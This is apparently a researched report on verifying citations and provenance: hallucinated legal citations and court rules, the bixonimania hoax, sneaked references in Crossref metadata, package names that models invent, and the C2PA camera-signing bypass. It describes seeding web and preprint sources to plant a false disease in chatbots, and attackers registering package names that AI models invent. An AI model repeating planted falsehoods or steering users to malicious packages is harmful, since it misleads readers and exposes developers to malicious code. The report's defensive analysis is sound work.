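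The table shows how four of the brief's citations would fare in a lookup and in a search for the quoted words.

| Citation in the brief | Citation lookup | Search for the quotation in the cited case | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schimmel v. Levin*, with two invented sentences about summary judgment | Passes | Not found | The case never mentions summary judgment |
| *Heckert v. MacDonald*, with the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" | Passes | Not found | The case is about attorney fees |
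| *Peake v. Underwood*, paraphrased | Passes | No quotation to search for | The case does not address the point |
| *Goldstine v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co.*, with a Westlaw number | Not found | No opinion to search | The case appears not to exist |

*Schimmel* passes a lookup because it is a real decision and the brief cited its name, volume and page correctly. The quotation and the description of the case were false, but neither is part of the identifier. A lookup would flag only *Goldstine* among the four, and it would return the same message for many real cases that have only a Westlaw number.

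A quotation search needs the full text of the opinion, which CourtListener often has. The program first removes line breaks and page numbers and standardises the quotation marks. Lawyers mark omissions with dots and their own changes with square brackets, so the program splits the quotation at those points and searches the opinion for each piece in order. An invented sentence of ordinary length will fail, because it is extremely unlikely to match the real text by chance. Developers can build the same check into an AI research assistant.

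An exact search of the complete opinion also catches small changes, because a single changed word breaks the match. Liu and colleagues altered genuine quotations by one or two words, for example turning "falls within those carve-outs" into "resides within those exclusions". The GPT-5 agent caught 82.6 per cent of these misquotations. An exact search would catch all of them at far lower cost. It would also flag typing errors and badly scanned opinions, so the program should show the closest passage and let a person decide.

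The program should search only the cited opinion. In an earlier Delaware case, *An v. Archblock*, a litigant attributed to a real decision the words "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." The judge searched more widely and could not find them in any case (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). The same search might now succeed, because the judge's order reprints the sentence. The *Noland* opinion likewise reprints the invented words from *Schimmel*. A program that searched all case law would find the invented quotations in these rulings and could pass them as genuine, much as Google Scholar lists papers that exist only in other papers' bibliographies.

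Noland's lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to check it, according to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* by Mixon, the managing attorney of the court that decided the case. The lawyer admitted the fabrications came from his use of AI and said he had not known AI could invent legal authorities. The judges concluded that he had not read the cases he cited. They ordered him to pay $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and they had another copy sent to the State Bar.

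The judges awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, who had not told the court about the fabrications and seem to have learned of them only when the judges raised the matter. Opposing lawyers miss such errors in other cases too. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge found eight unsuitable authorities or inaccurate quotations in one motion, while the other side had flagged only one quotation.

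A quotation search is also easy to evade. In January 2026 the defendants in a Delaware dispute over legal fees pointed out invented cases and quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but according to the judge's letter, *Leiske v. Kidd* (Will, 2026), he had removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements. The corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries that does not appear in that case. Without quotation marks, a program has no exact words to look for, so the error can be found only by checking whether the case supports the claim. Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent caught 84 per cent of misrepresented cases, but it raised too many false alarms for a court to rely on it alone.

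### What courts now require

American lawyers already vouch for their citations when they sign a federal filing, because under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure the signature certifies that existing law supports the arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. Many judges have nevertheless added orders about AI. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations* describes rules in the federal district courts of Nebraska and Hawaii that require lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they have verified the output. A judge can discover a false certification only after the filing has entered the record.

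Florida's Supreme Court has replaced differing local orders of this kind with one statewide rule. Under *In re: Amendments to Rule 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026), anyone who signs a filing declares that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and also covers people without lawyers. A judge can test the declaration without finding out whether the filer used AI, which is an advantage over disclosure rules. Sawicki's *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* (2026) reports that a Connecticut committee has proposed a verification rule under which citation errors from misused AI could end a case.

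Another proposal would make lawyers link every cited opinion, statute and regulation to a reputable database. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) reports that several judges are watching a court system in Illinois that is introducing such a rule. A lawyer looking for the page to link will notice if the case does not exist, and a judge can open the link with one click. But the links would not have stopped most of the errors in *Noland*, where the cases were real. The proposal also exempts people who represent themselves, who account for 59 per cent of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* quotes a legal ethics specialist who doubts that the rule would reduce invented cases and fears that it would burden overworked lawyers.

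These rules leave the checking to the filer. Liu and colleagues suggest that law clerks could use AI agents to screen filings. A simpler version would run the CourtListener lookup when someone uploads a document. The service handles 60 citations a minute, so most briefs would take about a minute. Because roughly one real citation in ten may be missing from the database, the court should not automatically reject a filing when a lookup fails. It could ask for a copy of each missing case, which a filer who has read the case can easily supply.

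### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

There is little sign so far that sanctions deter people from filing invented citations. In Canada, the number of decisions flagging them rose from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025, and reached 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, despite repeated warnings to the profession. Within three months of *Noland*, the California Court of Appeal published two more orders about lawyers who had relied on fabricated authority, *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025) and *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025). Those lawyers may have filed their briefs before *Noland* appeared, so the orders do not prove that they ignored its warning. If the fall in Charlotin's quarterly figures lasts, either better models or fear of punishment could explain it.

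Most financial penalties are small. Among the American entries in Vaquill's count in which lawyers had to pay, the median amount is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204. These amounts include both penalties and awards of the other side's legal fees. At an illustrative $300 an hour, $3,000 pays for ten hours of reading, so the money alone may not deter a lawyer who thinks detection is unlikely. Public embarrassment and professional discipline add to the deterrent, but discipline means little to people who represent themselves.

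Training has limits as well. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had taken its AI ethics course. The lawyer gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its policy and training. She did not order him to take another AI ethics course, since he had already taken several and led the firm's own training.

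## False records with genuine DOIs

A registry lookup catches an invented paper because nobody has registered it. If someone registers a false work, or adds false details to the record of a real one, the lookup returns a match and the checker accepts it. In 2024, researchers in Sweden obtained DOIs for two hoax papers about a disease that does not exist, and a medical journal then published an article that cited the hoax. Publishers have also registered tens of thousands of references that their articles do not contain.

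### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She and her team made up bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. In early 2024 they began to spread the name through two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she also invented a university and a lead author because she expected AI systems to give academic sources more weight.

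The first paper was Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*. Its abstract puts the frequency of the disease at roughly one person in 90,000. Preprints.org received the paper on 15 April 2024, approved it ten days later and posted it on 26 April with the DOI 10.20944/preprints202404.1687.v1. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial of blue light on 50 people. It went online on 6 May, two days after submission.

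Chatbots were already repeating the name in April. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on a report in *Nature*, quotes an answer from that month in which Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. The first preprint was available only for the last five days of April, and the second appeared later, so any earlier answers must have relied on the blog posts or copies of them. Osmanovic Thunström had thought the blog posts too few to have any effect, but she found that the chatbots used them too. When she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

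The false claim therefore didn't need a DOI to reach chatbots, but the preprints gave scientists something to cite. On 27 November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. Patients with more severe cases reported more screen time. Discussing this result, the paper describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and says that research on the mechanism is under way.

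Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that the three doctors had cited the hoax preprints as legitimate sources and that *Cureus* retracted their paper once the hoax came to light. Until then, anyone looking for a second source on bixonimania could have found one in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the doctors' citation made language models treat the disease as better established, but she gives no before-and-after comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

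### The hoax under the five questions

Suppose an AI system cites the first preprint for the claim that bixonimania affects about one person in 90,000. The table applies the five citation questions to the preprint as it stood in 2024.

| Question | Result for the preprint |
|---|---|
| Does the item exist? | Passes: the DOI leads to a record |
| Is it the item described? | Passes: title, authors and date agree with the record |
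| Is it unchanged? | No sign of a change, though nothing proves it |
| Does it support the claim? | Passes: the abstract gives the figure |
| Is the claim true? | Fails: the disease does not exist |

The identity check passes even though the authors are fictional, because it compares the names in the citation with the names in the record, and the same people supplied both. With a digital signature, the hoax would also have passed on the third question, because the file was exactly what its creators had uploaded. The support check passes too, since the hoax contains exactly the claim that the AI attributes to it. The problem shows up only at the last question, which neither a registry nor a signature can answer.

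A reader of the full text would have had plenty of warning. The second preprint states that the team recruited "fifty made-up individuals". It acknowledges a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, for "its work in advanced trickery". It sorts patients into skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. An AI model with the full text could probably have spotted these jokes, but that would be little evidence that it could detect a serious forgery, because a forger would leave them out.

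A simple program could have flagged the second preprint from its reference list. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team began to spread the name. No such articles can exist, so if Preprints.org had looked up the references at submission, it should have found at least three without a match. Several missing works in so short a list would have justified a question to the authors. The check would also catch a careless forger who let a chatbot write the bibliography, but not one who cited only real papers.

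### References that exist only in the metadata

A registrant can also falsify the record of a real article. The reference list that a publisher deposits with Crossref is separate from the one readers see, so the two need not match. Crossref stores what it receives and states in its documentation that "we don't curate or clean up the metadata in any way". Databases such as Dimensions then copy the list and count each entry as a citation of the work it names.

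Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaked references*, describe how publishers have misused this step. The researchers became suspicious of an article that had gained 107 citations in under two months but had only 62 downloads. Google Scholar showed no citations. Most of the 107 supposedly came from three journals of an Indian publisher, Technoscience Academy, but the references were only in the articles' metadata, not in their text.

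One of those articles shows what happened along the way:

| Where the list appears | References | Of these, in the article itself |
|---|---|---|
| The article, as PDF and web page | 7 | 7 |
| Crossref | 47 | 7 |
| Dimensions | 13 | 0 |

The publisher had added 40 references to works on unrelated subjects. Dimensions then kept 13 of the false references and lost all seven genuine ones.

To measure the problem across the three journals, Besançon and colleagues collected the reference lists from the publisher's website and from Crossref. Matching individual references is difficult when each source formats them differently, so the researchers compared only the totals. For each article they calculated:

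surplus = references registered − references in the article

A positive surplus is the minimum number of added references. The true number can be higher, because missing genuine references cancel out false ones. In the example above, Dimensions has a surplus of 13 − 7 = 6, although all 13 of its references are false. A publisher that replaced every genuine reference with a false one would have a surplus of zero.

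Of 3,506 articles, 230 had surplus references in Crossref. The surplus came to 5,978 references, or 9.1 per cent of the 65,836 that the journals had registered. Some of it was only carelessness. One article's 150 references appeared twice, and another's 27 appeared four times. The figure of at least 9 per cent therefore includes errors as well as deliberate manipulation. The share due to manipulation is unknown but was probably large, because the added references mostly benefited two scholars, who gained 3,103 and 1,564 citations.

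In a second investigation, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) found a larger case at the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*, also based in India. The journal's metadata had 2,782 records containing 80,205 added references, an average of 29 each, all to the journal's own articles. Times Higher Education's *Open-access journal sanctioned over metadata ‘manipulations’* (2025) reports that one paper received 6,059 undue citations, and that some articles supposedly cited work published only six days earlier. The journal blamed an employee's mistake.

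A user of Crossref's data had noticed a mismatch between the journal's metadata and its articles, and a group of independent investigators then reported it too. Crossref's *Finding sneaked references in the scholarly literature* explains that its data scientists joined the researchers to test automatic ways of finding such cases by comparing each record with the PDF of the article. A program extracts the bibliography from the PDF and looks for registered references that are missing from it, which requires no judgement about what the references mean.

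Applying this to the whole literature is harder. Times Higher Education reports that more than a million papers had at least five more references in their metadata than in their bibliographies. Duplicates can produce such a surplus, and so can software that misses part of a bibliography, which is the kind of extraction failure that caused İlter's 939 false alarms. The papers are therefore worth checking, but their number is weak evidence of the extent of fraud. Crossref says it has seen no evidence of a large-scale problem.

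A program could begin with the largest discrepancies. The 230 articles in the first study had 4,426 references on the publisher's website and 10,404 in Crossref, so the typical manipulation more than doubled the list. Setting the threshold at double would avoid flagging most articles with minor extraction errors. It would also miss a publisher that added only two or three references to each article, even though these would add up to many citations over thousands of articles.

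These manipulations inflate citation counts but do not make a nonexistent paper look real. An AI research tool that ranks papers by citations would still favour those with inflated counts. An auditor who relied on Crossref's reference lists, without opening the articles, would check references that are not in the articles and could miss some that are.

### Who can register a DOI

Crossref accepts organisations that produce scholarly or professional material, including museums and banks as well as publishers. According to *ISR part two*, Crossref's 2022 account of its membership policy, staff check that an applicant seems able to meet its obligations, is not excluded by sanctions, has described itself truthfully, and has not been expelled before. They do not assess the quality of its publications. In the year before the account appeared, Crossref admitted 2,322 members and declined 39 applications,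 34 of which came in effect from one organisation that it had already expelled.

Crossref limits what each member may register. A publisher can register articles only in journals that it owns or that the owner has appointed it to publish. The server that hosts a preprint registers its DOI, and the author may not register one independently. Only the funder can register a grant. These rules establish who is responsible for a record without requiring anyone to review its contents. Osmanovic Thunström's team did not have to join Crossref or invent a publisher, because Preprints.org accepted the papers and supplied the DOIs.

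General repositories are even easier to use. Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives a DataCite DOI to nearly any document that an account holder uploads, without peer review. This helps researchers share data or software, but it also means that a DOI alone is not evidence that anyone besides the author has looked at the document.

Crossref keeps the barriers to membership low partly because new publishers need time to learn good practice, and must be members to demonstrate it. Almost 58 per cent of new members in 2022 joined through sponsors, which help organisations that cannot easily join alone because of cost, language or technical problems. Stricter entry checks would fall most heavily on these organisations. Crossref also argues that open metadata exposes bad behaviour, and the first study of added references supports this. Crossref publicly lists each member's registered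 DOIs, so once the researchers suspected one article, they could examine everything from the same publisher.

Exposure seldom leads to expulsion from Crossref, which keeps a public list of members expelled for breaking its rules. The list leaves out expulsions for unpaid bills or government sanctions. As of November 2025 it had 17 entries going back to 2019, nine of them for the publisher OMICS and organisations connected with it. Crossref has 23,000 members, so expulsion is a remote threat for most of them. In the case of the 80,205 references, Crossref stopped the member from registering more records and began expelling it. The journal's name is not on the list, though the membership may have been in another name.

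### Crossref's draft rules

Crossref could already expel a member for fraudulent use of metadata or identifiers. It was less clear about how to respond when a member's wider conduct raised concerns, according to Crossref's *Member Practices Working Group*. In July 2025, Crossref's board changed the membership terms to require members to comply with a broader set of Member Practices. A consultation on the draft (2026) ran from August to 9 October 2026, and Crossref planned to publish the final version in December.

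Crossref's draft addresses both kinds of false record. It prohibits members from registering references that are missing from the article's own list, and requires them to ensure that authors are real people who contributed to the work. Members must also respond to concerns within weeks. A pattern of running a paper mill or selling authorship or references becomes explicit grounds for expulsion.

The draft would make violations easier to punish but would not prevent them. Crossref would still accept a deposit without comparing it with the article, and would still leave individual cases to the member concerned. Under these rules, someone would still have had to notice that the bixonimania preprints were a hoax and report them. Crossref would then have passed the report to the server and expected an investigation. The draft also says that Crossref would expect a retraction if a researcher wrote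 from an institutional address to deny having written a paper. That would help real people whose names a forger has used, but it wouldn't help when the author is invented, because there is no researcher to write in.

Besançon and colleagues recommended in 2023 that publishers and Crossref compare registered references with published ones. Crossref could do this for a random sample of each member's open-access articles, with a person reviewing any large discrepancy. A sample of 50 articles would be enough to expose a publisher that had altered most of its records. If only 6.6 per cent of articles had a surplus, as at Technoscience Academy, the chance of finding at least one would be

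1 − (1 − 0.066)⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

This assumes that the software recognises every altered record it examines. An honest publisher would have to answer an occasional query, which is a much smaller burden than proving its reliability before joining.

### Package names that models invent

Software developers face a similar problem. They build on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that they download by name from public registries such as PyPI for the language Python. Almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name. AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under such a name, and the next programmer who follows the model's advice will install it. Checking that the package exists would catch the model's error only before the attacker registers the name.

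For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those recommended by open models did not exist. They then took 500 of the prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43 per cent of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39 per cent it never came back. These models are now old, and current ones may invent fewer names.

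Repetition determines whether registering an invented name is worthwhile. If people make n similar requests and the model gives the same invented name with probability r, the expected number of people who receive it is

n · r

If the model produces the same name in half of 10,000 requests, 5,000 people would receive it. The attacker reaches hardly anyone if the model invents a different name almost every time.

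*GhostCite* showed through repeated runs that models seldom invent the same citation twice. A reference has a title, several authors, a journal and a date, so it can vary in far more ways than a package name, which is one or two words and often a predictable combination of the task and the programming language. A forger who registered a paper to match one model's invented citation would therefore rarely deceive another reader.

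The exceptions are fabrications that people have already copied, such as Tay's nonexistent paper. If someone uploaded a document with its title and supposed authors to a repository, all 43 citations of it would match a record, and checkers that now flag them might accept them. But as the bixonimania case shows, a forger who wants to promote a false claim can more easily publish it under a new name and let chatbots find it, because he doesn't have to predict what a model will invent.

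Installing a malicious package can immediately run an attacker's code on the programmer's computer, whereas a false paper does damage only if someone believes it. Developers therefore have more reason to accept delays and restrictions on new packages than scholars do on new papers.

### Defences and what they cost newcomers

A checker can look beyond whether a record exists and ask who registered it, how old it is, whether anyone has withdrawn it, and whether other databases agree. These tests would have performed very differently in the two cases:

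| Test | Bixonimania preprints | Added references | Honest people it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation of the registrant | Little help: the server also hosts genuine research | Useful only after exposure | New and small publishers |
| Minimum age of the record | Needs a wait of about two years | No help | Anyone with recent results |
| Retraction data | Works once the server withdraws the paper | No help: the articles are not at fault | Almost nobody |
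| Comparison with other databases | Some help | Exposed the first case | Authors and journals that few databases cover |

Reputation works best against a registrant that investigators have already caught. A checker could distrust every record from a publisher with a history of false metadata, which would be unfair only to the honest authors who had published there. Distrusting unknown publishers is much less fair. Crossref has expelled two to three members a year on average. Even if about 25 of the 2,322 organisations that joined in a year were dishonest, ten times the average number expelled, a rule against new members would treat about 92 honest organisations as suspects for every dishonest one. The rule would also have accepted the bixonimania preprints, since Preprints.org was not new.

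Requiring papers to reach a minimum age gives others time to notice a fake, but a six-month wait would not have prevented the citation in *Cureus*. The first preprint had been online for seven months when the journal published the paper that mentioned bixonimania. According to the notice on the second preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, Preprints.org withdrew it on 10 April 2026 because of "fabricated and non-authentic content", 23 months after it appeared. A checker that required papers to be two years old would reject most current research and do the most harm to young researchers, whose work is all recent.

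Comparing dates is more useful. Crossref records when it received a deposit, and the publisher cannot choose that date. If a paper supposedly appeared in 2019 but was first deposited in 2026, and other works cited it in between, someone may have registered a document to match a fabricated reference. The same pattern arises when a small society digitises its old journals and registers them for the first time. Anyone who finds such a mismatch should therefore ask for the original issue, which the society can supply but a forger would have to fake.

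Retraction data is the easiest defence to apply and the fairest to newcomers, because it affects only works that a publisher has withdrawn. Since 2025 Crossref's public interface has included the retractions collected by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers. A checker must read this status as well as test the DOI, because Crossref, in its draft, tells members to keep the DOIs of withdrawn works active and point them to a page that explains the withdrawal. A program that only tests whether a DOI resolves will therefore still accept a withdrawn hoax. This defence is also slow. The bixonimania papers passed for genuine for almost two years, even though they were full of jokes and meant to be found out.

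Comparing databases works if they collect their information independently. The first set of added references came to light because Google Scholar, which gathers much of its data from the articles themselves, showed zero citations where Crossref showed 107. Dimensions, SpringerLink and OpenAlex all draw on Crossref, so agreement among them may only mean that they have copied the same false record. Disagreement between databases can also cast suspicion on honest authors, because Google Scholar and PubMed cover different literatures and a genuine paper from a regional journal may appear in only one database.

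A checker can also look up the people and institutions behind a paper. Crossref and DataCite's *Metadata for research integrity* (2026) advises publishers on which details help others judge a work's integrity. These include ORCID iDs, which identify researchers, and ROR IDs, which identify research organisations, and members can register both. Osmanovic Thunström's fictional authors worked at an invented university in an invented city, so a search for the institution should have found nothing. An ORCID iD would have been weaker evidence, because anyone can create one under any name. The institutional check would unfairly flag independent scholars and people at new or very small organisations. A preprint server could reduce the harm by asking such authors for one more piece of evidence, such as a supervisor or colleague who can confirm who they are. Bixonimania's fictional lead author would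 have had difficulty providing this.

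## Signed photographs and the C2PA standard

Some cameras sign each photograph as they take it. This relies less on people's honesty than a registry does, because the camera creates the record itself, whereas a registry accepts whatever its members deposit. Most of these cameras follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The standard's signed records, called Content Credentials, are meant to show whether anyone has altered a picture since a camera or editing program signed it. However, in September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture. Most photographs also still reach readers without any record.

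### The parts of a signed record

The document that holds a picture's provenance is the manifest, which usually sits inside the image file.

The camera's software first writes a set of statements called assertions. C2PA requires one of them to record whether a camera captured the file, an AI model generated it, or someone opened an existing file to edit it. Others can record the camera model, the time, the place and any edits.

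The software then hashes the image data and stores the resulting fingerprint, h, in another assertion, which ties the manifest to this one image. Next, the software hashes every assertion and lists the results in a short document, the claim, which it signs. With H for the hash function, A₁ to Aₙ for the assertions, C for the claim and σ for the signature:

h = H(image data)

C = [H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ)], where one assertion contains h

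σ = Sign(camera's secret key, C)

The signature covers only the claim, but the hashes extend its protection to the assertions and the image. Some bytes, which the standard calls the exclusion range, have to stay outside the image's hash. The manifest is one example, because it is part of the file and a file cannot contain its own hash.

A certificate connects the camera's key to the camera's maker. An authority signs the certificate, a higher authority may vouch for the first, and so on up a chain. Verification software trusts the key if the chain leads to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

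Finally, the camera can ask an independent timestamp authority to sign the signature's hash together with the current time:

τ = Sign(authority's secret key, [H(σ), time])

The optional timestamp, τ, proves that the signature existed by that time. Without it, a verifier may be unable to tell whether the camera signed before its certificate expired.

### One photograph from camera to reader

Lynch and Hanna (2025) report in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10 phones were the first to attach Content Credentials to every photo from Google's camera app. If a reporter photographs a flooded street with a Pixel 10, the phone writes and signs a manifest recording that a camera captured the image.

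The reporter then crops and brightens the picture in a program that supports the standard. The edits change the image data, so the first fingerprint no longer matches. The program writes a second manifest with a new fingerprint and a list of the edits. It includes the phone's manifest as an "ingredient" and signs the result with its own key.

A newspaper publishes the file, and a reader uploads a copy to a verification website. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out the order of the checks. The website's software finds the latest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the timestamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It compares the assertions with the hashes in the claim and repeats the process for the ingredient. Last, it compares the image with its fingerprint.

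If everything agrees, the website reports the record as valid. This means that a Pixel phone and an editing program with trusted certificates signed these statements, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. The statements can still be false. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that a valid manifest can contain arbitrary statements, added either at the original signing or by someone who signed the file again later. The newspaper could also print a genuine picture of a different flood under a false caption. An AI image with an accurate manifest is also valid, so a valid record does not show that the picture is a photograph.

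If the reporter had used a program that does not support the standard, the reader would have found either no manifest or one whose fingerprint did not match. Ordinary software can therefore cause a check to fail.

### How a Nikon camera signed an AI image

Nikon introduced Content Credentials on the Z6III on 27 August 2025, through a software update and an online service that issued a certificate to each camera. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and others whose work requires a high level of trust. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to bypass it.

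PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack got the camera to sign a picture taken with another camera. The Z6III can overlay several exposures in one picture, and one of them can be a picture already on the memory card. The software did not check whether that picture had come from a signing camera. Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with a second Z6III that had no certificate. He then moved the card to the signing camera and overlaid the picture with a black shot taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result, and a public verification website accepted it. He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

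The hash, signature and certificate all worked as designed, and Horshack did not steal a key, but the statement they protected, that the camera had captured this image, was false. A false DOI record has the same weakness, except that here the false statement came from a device.

Nikon suspended the service and later emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reprints the email. The suspension had only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing photographs until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service.

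Revocation also cancelled the proof on honest users' pictures. Nikon told them that their credentials "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". It could not distinguish their files from forgeries, because both carried the same kind of signature. Timestamps would not have helped. When someone steals a key, a verifier can still trust signatures from before the theft, but this flaw had existed since the service began, so there were no earlier signatures to trust.

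The forgeries could still pass verification. A revoked certificate looks unchanged, so software has to check with the issuer whether it is still valid, and PetaPixel found that the available tools did not do this by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forged images failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available verification program, to make the check standard.

Horshack's certificate was revoked in November 2025, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). More than six months later, Adobe's verification tool still marked the signature on the AI image as valid. Another tool marked it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Nikon's service had not returned by late August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

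### Security tests of the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined version 2.2 of the standard, several verification tools and the programme that certifies products. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, modelling them mathematically to work out what an attacker could do. They concluded that C2PA meets neither of its claimed security goals, which are to reveal tampering with the manifest and with the protected parts of the file.

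In the formulas above, the timestamp τ depends on the signature σ, but the signed claim C does not refer to τ. Someone can therefore remove the timestamp and attach a new one to the same signature, and the verification tools show the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so the new date would be later than the original, which could help someone pass off a photograph of an old flood as recent. If the signed assertions include the camera's own date, anyone who checks it can see that it contradicts the new timestamp.

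Another weakness is that the Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's location in the exclusion range, so that the photographer can delete it later for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one image, and a certified verification tool displayed the false location without a warning. They recommend additional signatures, which would let the photographer delete the location but reveal any alteration.

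A signed image can also stop passing verification over time. The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image as part of a trial, and it passed verification in January 2025. A year later the same unaltered file failed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a provenance record that lasts a year is of little use for them.

C2PA has responded mainly by revising the standard. Version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of the suggestions made by Golaszewski and colleagues, who found that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA leaves revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, sends a query about an individual certificate to its issuer, who could learn that someone is examining a particular photographer's picture. The researchers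 reply that a downloadable list of all revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids such lists.

Better revocation checks and timestamps would fix several of these faults without changing the basic design, but protecting the devices is harder. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's camera app, which has C2PA's highest security rating.

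Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This is sound advice for a court or reader who receives a file from a stranger, but a news agency that owns its cameras, keeps the original files and sets its software to check for revocation avoids several of the weaknesses they describe.

### Signing inside the sensor

In September 2026 Apple introduced its own signing system on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) objects that other systems sign a picture only after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the software can replace the picture before it is signed. In Apple's reference mode, the image sensor signs the raw pixel values before they leave the sensor. An imported picture like Horshack's would lack that signature.

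Apple also records both the earliest and the latest time the phone could have taken a picture, whereas a C2PA timestamp gives only the latest. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and puts the most recent one into the record. After taking the picture, it requests another. If the tokens read 14:00 and 14:16, the phone took the picture between those times.

If the photographer wants to publish a photo, the phone sends the raw sensor data to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, convert the data into a viewable image with as little processing as possible and sign the result. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the photographer ends up with two images, a normal one to edit freely and a reference image that shows what the sensor recorded. Apple also runs an AI model that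 looks for data that its sensors should not produce, and it can revoke all images from a suspicious sensor. Apple keeps that model's workings secret, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing them would help attackers.

A secure sensor can still photograph a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Every signature would be genuine, and the record would accurately show that a camera took the photograph. Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS and received a briefing from Apple, notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud check looks for such pictures. Sony's service can verify that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject instead of a flat screen, according to the company's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026). This check would not detect a staged scene, and it would probably reject a genuine photograph of a poster or painting.

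### Who signs and who shows the record

The number of signing devices has grown, but their records differ in scope and many require the user to opt in. Sony opened its service to individual photographers in December 2026. They can now share a verification result as a web page, according to Pageau's *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (2026). Google announced in May that it would extend Content Credentials to video on three generations of its phones, according to Jetstream (2026). iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports that Apple's feature launched with restrictions in the EU and China.

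| Device | What it signs | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every photo from the camera app; video announced in May 2026 | On by default for photos |
| Sony cameras in its service for individuals | Still images, not video | Since December 2026; news organisations have a separate service |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Photos taken in reference mode, under Apple's own system | Opt-in, with regional restrictions at launch |
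| Nikon Z6III | Photos, until the suspension | Still disabled in August 2026 |

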